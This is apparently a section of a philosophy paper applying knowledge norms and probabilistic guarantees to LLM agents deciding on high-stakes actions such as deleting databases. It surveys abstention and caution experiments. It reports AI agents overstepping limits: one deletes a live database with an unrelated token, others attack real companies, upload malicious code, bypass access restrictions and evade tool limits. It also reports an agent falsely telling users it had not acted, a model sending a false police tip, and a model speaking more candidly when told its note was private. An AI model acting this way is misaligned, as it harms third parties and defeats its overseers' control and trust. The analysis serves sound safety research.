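Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same local state can lead to different actions. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models the same 19 tasks ten times each, using tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On average, the models used between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tools per task, and 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, run at a common temperature (the setting that controls how random the output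 is). Lowering the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the variation. In tests for *The Great Pretender* (2026), repeated answers at temperature zero matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The third step of the proof therefore fails for agents that choose at random, because an agent that acts at one point might not act at another where it has the same local state. But these agents still need knowledge. Suppose an agent that has read only the inventory deletes the database one time in ten. Nothing in its local state depends on whether the database is live, so it is just as likely to delete a live one, and there is a possible run in which it does. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, prove that the principle still holds for actions chosen at random, provided that the condition depends only on what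 has happened so far, as "this database holds no live data" does.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a related result for language model agents. If an agent can look up exactly the same information in two situations, it is equally likely to act in both before asking the user a question. Adding a line to its prompt or an extra check changes its behaviour equally in both, unless the addition gives it access to new information.

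In the experiments, a user asked an agent to cancel or delete a record, such as a flight reservation in a particular name. When only one record matched, 36 older agents acted in 80% of runs. When two matched but the search returned only the first, they acted in 79%, and the newest Claude and GPT models tested acted in at least 93%. Telling the agents to act only within what the user had authorised made most of the older ones more cautious, but each agent's rates in these two cases stayed within nine percentage points of each other. When the search listed both records, the older agents acted in only 20% of runs and the newest models never did.

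In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, when a search returned the wrong customer first, agents altered that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. The results show that caution helps little when an agent's information is the same in the good case and the bad one. They do not show that the mistakes were unavoidable, because the agents could have asked the user.

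A designer could also take the final decision away from the language model. In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which the model suggests actions and a separate program, the guard, permits them only if certain conditions hold. These conditions can include knowledge, which they define as having probability 1. They report no experiments, but they prove that changing the probabilities of the possible histories doesn't affect the knowledge conditions, as long as each history keeps a probability above zero. The guard would therefore block an action that requires knowing the inventory is up to date if its records don't rule out that an engineer forgot to update it, however unlikely that is.

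### Guarantees that allow some failures

Few agents can guarantee that a condition always holds when they act, so Zamir and Moses ask what follows if it only has to hold with high probability. They define the agent's degree of belief as the probability of the condition given the agent's local state. This is closer to epistemic probability than to credence, since the agent need not have calculated it or feel that confident.

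The main theorem is that when an agent acts, its average degree of belief that the condition for acting holds equals the probability that it holds. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob want to fire at the same moment, but each message between them has a 0.1 chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages telling him to fire. He fires if at least one arrives, which has a probability of 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Before firing, he sends back "yes" or "no" to tell her whether he will. Alice fires whether she hears "yes", "no" or nothing.

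| What Alice hears | Probability of hearing it | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Alice's average degree of belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is also the probability that Bob fires when she does. The plan is very reliable even though Alice sometimes fires when she is certain that Bob won't. If she didn't fire after hearing "no", the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise to 0.99 / 0.991, or about 0.999.

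Since the average must be high, low degrees of belief must be rare. Zamir and Moses prove that if the condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε its degree of belief at that moment is at least 1 − ε. They say such an agent must "probably approximately know" that the condition holds.

For example, suppose at least 99% of the databases an agent deletes are test copies. Then ε is 0.1, so in at least 90% of its deletions, the database is at least 90% likely to be a test copy given the agent's information. If the probability were below 0.9 in more than 10% of deletions, the average would be below 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99, even if the probability were 1 in all the others. If the guarantee is 99.99%, both figures rise from 90% to 99%.

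The bound cannot use the same figure as the guarantee. To adapt one of Zamir and Moses's constructions, suppose that 990 of 1,000 databases are test copies, and that one of these has a label proving that it is a test copy. The other 999 databases look identical. An agent that deletes all 1,000 satisfies a 99% guarantee, but the chance that any given unlabelled database is a test copy is just under 99% (989 in 999). The agent's degree of belief therefore reaches 99% for only one of the 1,000 deletions.

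This agent's grounds for the other 999 deletions are like those of someone who believes a lottery ticket will lose. The probabilistic theorem does not require any particular type of evidence, so an agent can satisfy it without having what most philosophers would call knowledge.

The theorem also has assumptions that may be hard to meet in practice. There must be finitely many possible runs, each with a fixed probability. To apply the result, a company would need to know roughly how often its engineers forget to update the inventory. The agent must also have access to the time and perform the action at most once per run, although we can relax the last condition by treating its first deletion, second deletion and so on as different actions.

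### Guarantees and norms

Moses's theorem states what a guarantee requires, unlike the knowledge norm of action, which states what an agent ought to do. The theorem doesn't settle whether a company should want the guarantee. A bank might reasonably let its machines pay out small sums while they are cut off, accepting some losses so that customers like Alice can get their money. The stakes matter to this choice, but they don't affect what the machine knows in Moses's sense, which depends only on its local state and the possible runs.

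Unlike a norm, which an agent can break with an excuse, the theorem has no exceptions. If an agent could delete a database without knowing that the data was not live, the guarantee that it never deletes live data was false from the start, even if every deletion so far has been harmless.

The norm is also about premises, while the theorem is about actions. A simple script that deletes a database only after locking and checking it could satisfy the theorem without treating anything as a reason. The theorem can therefore apply to AI agents even if they cannot have reasons, but it is not much use for judging someone's reasoning. The driver at the fork does not guarantee that the restaurant is on the left, so the theorem does not require them to know this and leaves open whether they may use it as a premise.

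## Experiments on whether language models act on their confidence and the stakes

An agent deciding whether to delete a database needs three abilities to act well under uncertainty. It must estimate the probability that the database is a test copy, set an action threshold that fits the possible loss, and delete the database only if the estimate is above the threshold. An agent could have some of these abilities and lack the others. For example, it could correctly estimate the probability at 0.98, work out that the possible loss requires a threshold of 0.99, and delete the database anyway.

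Most experiments on these abilities let a language model either answer a question or abstain (decline to answer). Some newer ones test agents that run commands and change files.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether confidence controls abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models were given 1,000 four-choice factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

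In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers measured their confidence in two ways. The first measure used the probabilities a model gave the four options just before it answered. The researchers rescaled these to be calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence, for example, were right about 80% of the time. For the second measure, verbal confidence, the researchers showed each model its answer again and had it rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".

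In the second phase, the models could also abstain. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. The lower its confidence in the first phase, the more likely it was to abstain. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as a question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily one could look up relevant text. The researchers inferred a threshold for each model, since none had been given, by finding the confidence at which it abstained half the time. The threshold was 38.6% for Gemma, 74.2% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o.

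In the third phase, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity, a method known as steering. They calculated the average difference in this activity between 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Adding this difference while Gemma responded to 500 other questions cut its abstention rate from about 28% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

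Steering changed something that controls abstention, but it may not have changed only confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing Gemma's best answer with the option to abstain, so the difference they extracted could partly be a tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most probable response, so this shift is nearly the same as the change in abstention it is meant to explain. The second phase avoids this problem because its confidence measure came from a test with no option to abstain.

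In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing adviser. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. The researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave its own confidence. A weight of 1 means that a one-point rise in confidence exactly offsets a one-point rise in the threshold.

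| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstention rate when free to abstain | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 1.49 |

Gemma gave its confidence too little weight. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 53.5%. GPT-4o reached that point at an even lower threshold, about 46%, because its strong general tendency to abstain outweighed the extra weight it gave its confidence. DeepSeek reached it at 75.7%, which is close to ideal.

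But even DeepSeek followed the instruction only loosely. According to the fitted curves, the threshold must rise by about 109 points, which is more than the whole scale, to raise DeepSeek's abstention rate from 20% to 80%, compared with about 46 points for Gemma.

These results are good evidence that confidence can help control what a model does. But they are weak evidence about how a model would set a threshold itself, because the researchers supplied it. The models also had to reply without first reasoning step by step, and there was no penalty for abstaining.

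### Working out a threshold from the stakes

An agent usually has to work out its own threshold from how bad a mistake would be. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested whether six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do this. Each model gained points for a right answer, lost points for a wrong one, and got 0 for refusing. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the formula for the action threshold implies that a model should answer only if it is more than 89% confident. If a right answer gains 8 and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold is 11%, so even a random guess among four options is worthwhile.

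In the most revealing case, a right answer gained nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. Yet the models refused to answer only 6–42% of a set of graduate-level science questions. When Wu and colleagues offered the same payoffs in a pure gamble, with four options to pick from but no question to answer, the models refused 93–99% of the time. They could reason about payoffs, but often failed to do so when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence.

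Wu and colleagues therefore split the task into separate prompts. A model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. The table shows average scores on the science questions, on a scale where 1 means answering everything correctly and 0 means refusing everything.

| Points for right / wrong | Action threshold | One prompt | Separate prompts |
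|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −8 | 0.89 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| 1 / −4 | 0.80 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| 4 / −1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 8 / −1 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Separate prompts helped a lot when the stakes were high and did slight harm when they were low. A single prompt that listed the same steps did not reliably help. Even with separate prompts, the models did worse on these questions at high stakes than they would have by refusing them all. This is probably because the models were overconfident. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right is much too high, it can calculate correctly and still answer when it should refuse.

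The failure persists in newer models. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, awarding one point for a right answer and deducting up to 100 for a wrong one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) similarly reports that frontier models warned of severe penalties typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time.

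The models' stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, but this was not a mistake, since only the threshold should have moved.

Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence and ignored the model's own decision. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5 mini's from −0.54 to −0.09. They conclude that models can often gauge their uncertainty but fail to act on it. This is only partly right, because the models' confidence estimates on this exam were also poor. Even with the correct threshold, all ten models scored below 0, the score for never answering. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

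Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence controlled abstention, while Wang and colleagues found almost no abstention. The prompt probably explains part of the difference. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained on only 4% of questions. Some models can evidently use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but they may need a particular prompt to do so.

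### Agents that can do damage

A wrong answer on an exam only loses points. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks much closer to the database example, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. The agents could run commands without asking for permission. Across 69 kinds of task, the researchers varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much harm a mistake could do.

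The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would be irreversible and spread through shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). These averages include runs in which the instruction named the target exactly, where high stakes are not much of a reason to hold back. The agents' behaviour when the target was unclear is therefore more worrying. When an instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects, they still acted in 59.5% of runs. When they did act, they changed the wrong object 75.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% when the target was clear.

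Ji and colleagues tested two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex 5.1 mini, as well as DeepSeek v4. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, for example because two records conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but only 59.1% of those that called for restraint.

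These agents were no more careful when they could do damage. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. For high-stakes actions, DeepSeek V4 Pro got both tasks right in 6.7% of pairs, the lowest share, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53.3%, the highest.

Many agents failed even though they had the relevant information. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged partway through, 74% of the agents that failed had already seen it in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 115 runs, an agent took the action and then told the user that it had not.

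Later Claude models held back correctly more often than earlier ones, by 13 percentage points, and later Gemini models did so by 22 points. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at holding back.

Agents may also respond more to explicit warnings than to facts that imply the same danger. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), agents worked on documents under a litigation hold, a legal duty to preserve evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven tasks when given an explicit risk warning, but in none when given a factual description of the same hold. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with the description. Seven tasks is a very small sample, only the DeepSeek result was statistically significant, and the effect did not consistently recur in a second setting. If the effect is real, an agent might hesitate over a database labelled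 "DANGER" but not over one whose log shows live orders.

Making agents more cautious in general isn't enough to fix these problems, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise, for example a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. It measured separately how well a model told good uses from bad ones and how ready it was to say yes. Steering the models could change this readiness without significantly changing how well they told the cases apart. Such a shift raised accuracy for models that had been too cautious and lowered it for models that had been too ready to act. Similarly, an agent that becomes more cautious about every database will delete fewer live ones, but also fewer test copies.

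### Asking first and predicting failure

In Ji and colleagues' experiment, how often agents asked the user which database they meant depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in one set-up, and DeepSeek v4 in 1.7%. The surrounding software also mattered. Codex 5.1 mini asked in 31.8% of runs with its maker's software and in 10.5% with another company's. Agents asked more often when the target was less clear, but not much more often when a mistake would do more harm. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is unclear, an agent has a definite question to ask, whereas a large possible loss signals danger without pointing to a missing fact.

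An agent can also be uncertain without acting on it. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed instructions from two speakers, one less reliable than the other. Some models were less confident about the less reliable speaker's instructions, but this did not reliably lead them to seek the information they needed. Training may help agents act on their uncertainty. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to ask for clarification when it is useful. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of instructions that left something out, and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

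An agent carrying out a long task also needs to estimate whether it will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents systematically overestimate their chances of success, and that their estimates are less well calibrated after they finish the work than before they start. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found overconfidence when models predicted their success before attempting a task.

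Training can also improve how well an agent predicts its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small agent received rewards for stating confidence that matched how its tasks turned out. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks it tended to fail. It remained much worse at telling whether a particular attempt was going wrong.

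### What the confidence measures capture

These experiments treat a number as the model's confidence, but that number may not be the model's credence. Keeling and Street examine three ways of getting such a number and doubt all of them.

- One can ask the model. But it chooses its words partly at random, so it might say "95%" once and "80%" the next time.
- One can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. The result depends on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature. Standard settings may avoid this distortion, but we would still need a reason to think that consistency reflects credence.
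- One can read off the probability the model gives to the word "yes". But credences are about propositions, not words. A model might also give some probability to "sure" and some to "probably", and it is unclear how to combine these into one number. Rewording the question can change the probabilities as well.

The calibrated measure that Kumaran and colleagues used has a similar problem. DeepSeek's raw probabilities were so overconfident that the researchers had to flatten them drastically to match its accuracy. The resulting number therefore partly reflects how often DeepSeek is right, which the model may not represent internally.

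Their results also provide the kind of evidence Keeling and Street found missing in 2024. On the view Keeling and Street discuss, a credence is a state that helps cause behaviour. If steering an internal state changes whether a model answers, and the same state predicts the model's reported confidence, we have some reason to call that state a credence. But verbal confidence and the calibrated measure can't both be accurate measures of a single credence, because they were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention independently of the other.

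Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that verbal confidence might mainly reflect a model's commitment to its answer. Eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each decided whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. For the four models without reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with the calibrated measure. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness.

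Kumaran describes verbal confidence as a sign of readiness to commit to an answer. This sounds more like outright belief, which Williamson describes as a disposition to rely on a proposition, than like a credence. If so, an agent that reports being 98% confident that a database is a test copy may mostly be signaling that it is about to treat this as settled. A company should then check the 98% against the agent's track record before using it in an expected-value calculation.

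### Calibrated confidence and knowledge

An agent with all three abilities might still act on something it does not know, because a probability of 0.98 based only on statistics can be perfectly calibrated without amounting to knowledge about any particular database. The agent that learned to predict its own failures had a similar limitation, because it was much better at predicting failure for kinds of task than for individual attempts.

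The question-answering experiments could not detect this difference because they score a correct answer the same whether the model knew it or guessed it. They also reward guessing when the penalty for errors is small. Guessing in those cases need not violate the knowledge norm, because a model can reason from the known odds that its guess is right.

Some of the agents' failures are easier to assess. An agent that deletes one of several objects matching "the old one" doesn't know that it has the right one. If it reasons from the premise that it does, it breaks the knowledge norm, and it has little excuse when it can see the other candidates. Most of these actions are also irrational by decision theory, because the agent had a substantial chance of being wrong and could have asked, so the results don't favour one standard over the other.

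Researchers could tell the standards apart by holding the probability and the stakes fixed and varying the kind of evidence. Suppose two agents must each decide whether to delete a database. One learns only that 98% of the databases are test copies. The other reads a configuration file that says this database is a test copy, and such files are right 98% of the time. If the possible loss is small, both agents may delete it, so the researchers would have to look at what the agents rely on afterwards. Under the knowledge norm, the agent with only the statistic should keep reasoning from "98% likely to be a test copy", while the agent that read the file might be entitled to reason from "it is a test copy".

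## What the norm would require before a high-stakes action

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade the limits of a page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

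One of the forms was for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

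Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so we shouldn't conclude that it believed it had seen someone. If Anthropic is right, the model's choice to send the tip depended on the premise that nobody would take it for a real one, not on the invented sighting. The page was good evidence against that premise, since it named a real case and a real police department. The model could also have filled in the form without sending it.

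A case from April 2026 is much closer to the database example. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes what happened at his company, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Its credentials didn't match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and, with one command, deleted the volume, which held the live database.

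When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. The agent wrote this explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. But the choice depended on whether the deletion would affect only staging, and it affected the live system too. The next morning, rental firms had customers arriving for cars and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and started rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, reports that the company later recovered all the data.

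### What the models wrote and what they believed

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed analysis of four other incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the exercise network could reach it. It almost never questioned this assumption, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

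Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed the code. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that examine new packages in isolation, but one firm's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

Anthropic initially said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks that what the models wrote doesn't support so strong a claim. In one test, the company interrupted copies of the incident and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when told its answer was a private note.

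If Mythos 5 used "this is a simulation" as a premise, it broke the knowledge norm, because the premise was false. The weaker norms do not seem to excuse it either, since the premise was also badly supported. Anthropic showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described its evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

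### Finding the premises

The steps that follow are inferences from the knowledge norm, which does not include a procedure for AI agents. None of the companies involved in these incidents refers to the norm.

An agent would first have to find the propositions on which its choice depends. It could go through its plan and ask of each assumption whether a different option would be best if the assumption were false. The PocketOS agent would have found at least these:

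- Only the staging environment uses this volume.
- If the deletion is a mistake, someone can undo it.
- The agent has permission to use this token for this purpose.

The first was false. The second was doubtful, because Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself and its API offered no way to undo a deletion. The third was apparently false too, since Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains.

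Strictly, the Action-Knowledge Principle does not require this search. It forbids an agent to reason from a premise it doesn't know, and an agent that never considers whether the police will read its tip has not reasoned from any premise about that. If ignoring a danger counted as assuming that it is absent, it would be hard to say which of countless unconsidered propositions an agent is assuming. Weatherson's rule deals with the case better. It allows an agent to leave a possibility out of a decision table only if the agent knows that the possibility is not actual. An agent that has never thought about detectives breaks this rule when it leaves out "a detective reads this".

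### Where each premise came from

Once the agent has found its premises, it can check where they came from. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* sorts tools into three classes. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, returns information about the outside world. A computation, such as sorting or filtering, transforms existing observations by a fixed procedure. A generator, such as a language model, produces new claims. Under the paper's rule, software may store the results of observers and computations as observations, but never those of generators.

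A proposition's warrant consists of the observations behind it and the rules of inference that lead from them to the proposition. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds an observation or a rule that someone has independently validated. Calling a tool does not in itself do either. The "check environment" tool described earlier, for example, adds no warrant because it only returns another language model's guess.

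The paper argues that circular support for claims is inevitable if the software treats claims from agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets claims from language models affect which other claims it accepts. Suppose the agent claims that the database is a test copy, and a second model, called as a tool, agrees. The software then counts the agreement as an observation supporting the claim, although neither model has looked at the database. Using a better second model would not remove the circularity, but labelling tools by class would, because the software could then exclude the agreement from its observations.

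A second model may still be a useful check, even though the argument shows that such software has no protection against circular support. The separate instances of Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence far more accurately than the first instance did, although they had no additional evidence. But one type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A second model seems to help when it sees the evidence without the first model's conclusion.

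The three classes also leave out reports. When the agent reads the inventory, it observes an entry that an engineer wrote, and it relies on the engineer for the claim that the database is a test copy. The paper would count a query that returned this entry as an observation. It seems better to distinguish four sources, as in this extension of the database example:

| Premise | Source | How it could be false | Possible check |
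|---|---|---|---|
| The inventory lists the database as a test copy | Observed by reading the entry | The agent opened an old copy of the inventory | Look at the file's date |
| The database is a test copy | Reported by an engineer | Someone has since moved live orders into it | Read the access log |
| Nobody will miss the data | Inferred from the line above | A team is using the test copy | Ask the team |
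| There is a working backup | Generated by a model from a folder's name | The folder is empty | Restore a file from it |

The source of a premise suggests what to check, but it does not settle whether the agent knows the premise. An engineer's report can give the agent knowledge, and an observation can be misleading. An inference needs no separate investigation if its premises are known and the step is sound, but a generated claim needs some evidence from the thing it is about.

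### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent has good reason to put the probability that the database is a test copy at 0.98, and deleting a test copy is again worth 1. The agent can delete the database now, leave it alone, or check first and delete it only if it is a test copy. Let c be the value lost by running a check that is never wrong. Checking has an expected value of 0.98 − c, because there is a 0.98 chance that the agent will then delete a test copy, and otherwise it will delete nothing.

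| Loss if the database is live | Delete now | Leave alone | Check first | Most that the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.98 − c | 0.18 |
| 49 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 − c | 0.98 |
| 99 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.98 − c | 0.98 |

When the loss is 99, deleting at once is worse than leaving the database alone, but checking first is better than either if the check's disutility is below 0.98. When the loss is 9, deleting at once is better than leaving the database alone, and the agent's probability is well above the action threshold of 0.90. Checking first is still better than deleting at once if the check's disutility is below 0.18, the expected loss it would remove (0.02 × 9). An agent that only compares its confidence with the threshold would miss this, because the threshold formula covers only two options, acting and holding back.

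Once the possible loss exceeds 49, increasing it further does not make the check more valuable. Without the check, the agent would leave the database alone, so the most it can gain from checking is the 0.98 it expects to make by deleting test copies.

Most checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose that a check never rejects a test copy but passes one live database in ten. After a pass, the probability that the database is a test copy rises from 0.98 to 0.98 / 0.982, or about 0.998. This is above the threshold of 0.99 for a loss of 99, so the agent may delete. For a loss of 999 the threshold is 0.999, so the agent should leave the database alone whatever the result, and running this check without others would waste time.

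### How a cheap check could remove knowledge

On Fantl and McGrath's principles, the mere availability of a check can stop the agent from knowing that the database is a test copy. These principles require the actual ranking of the agent's options to match their ranking on the assumption that p is true. Suppose the loss is 9 and reading the access log, which we again treat as a perfect check, lowers the payoff by 0.05.

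| Option | Actual expected value | Expected value assuming a test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Check first | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 |

If the agent couldn't read the log, it would meet the condition, because deleting the database beats leaving it alone in both columns. When it can read the log, it fails the condition, because checking is actually the best option but, assuming the database is a test copy, would only waste 0.05. The agent therefore doesn't know that it has a test copy, even though its evidence and the possible loss are the same in both cases.

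If a company gave its agent access to the log, the agent would therefore lose some of its knowledge until it checked the log. If checking had no downside, the agent would fail the condition at any probability below 1, because checking would be just as good as deleting if p were true, and slightly better given the agent's actual uncertainty about p.

Purists can reasonably count this result against Fantl and McGrath, saying that the agent's knowledge is unaffected and that the calculation already explains why it should look. But the result is less strange than it first appears. If an engineer asked an agent that hadn't looked whether it knew the database was a test copy, "I could find out in a second" would be a natural answer.

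If known propositions have probability 1, as Hawthorne and Stanley claim, checking is also pointless for an agent that already knows. If the agent knew that the database was a test copy, reading the log would only leave it 0.05 worse off. A defender of their view must therefore say that whenever a check is worth making, the agent doesn't yet know. Brown describes a surgeon who knows which kidney is diseased but should still read the notes. He can therefore accept the whole calculation without concluding that the agent lacks knowledge.

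### Checking a command before it runs

Some checks take very little compute. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests programs that inspect an agent's action before it takes effect, without calling another language model. It focuses mainly on silent failures, in which an action has the wrong effect and nothing signals an error. An agent that gets an error message can try again, but after a silent failure it carries on as if the action had worked.

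In the first experiment, a program checked 9,930 commands for 482 software tools. About a fifth were valid. The rest named a tool that didn't exist, had faulty syntax, or used an option the tool didn't support. The program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, taking about 2.5 milliseconds per command. Checking only the syntax and whether the tool existed caught half the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from checking options against the tools' help pages, which were sometimes incomplete. When the program abstained on one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors.

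The second experiment tested where an edit lands in a file. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and sometimes changed the files slightly before applying them, as a colleague might while an agent is working. Edits that identified their target by line number went wrong silently in 99.1% of these trials. For example, if someone adds a line at the top of a file, "replace line 40" overwrites the wrong line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never failed silently, so long as the software refused to act when it found more than one match. When the software took the first match instead, about 2% failed silently. A design that required a long enough quotation and refused unclear matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

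These programs check whether a command can do what it literally states but, as Althoubi points out, not whether the intended change is correct. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume was valid and did exactly what it stated, so such a check would presumably have let it through.

But the idea behind the second experiment would apply to the database. An instruction to delete database 17 is like an edit to line 40, because it takes effect whatever is there. An instruction to delete database 17 only if it has received no orders this week describes its target, and it deletes nothing if the description is wrong. If the server tests the description and locks the database at the moment of deletion, that also deals with the problem from Moses's theorem that an order could arrive after the agent has checked.

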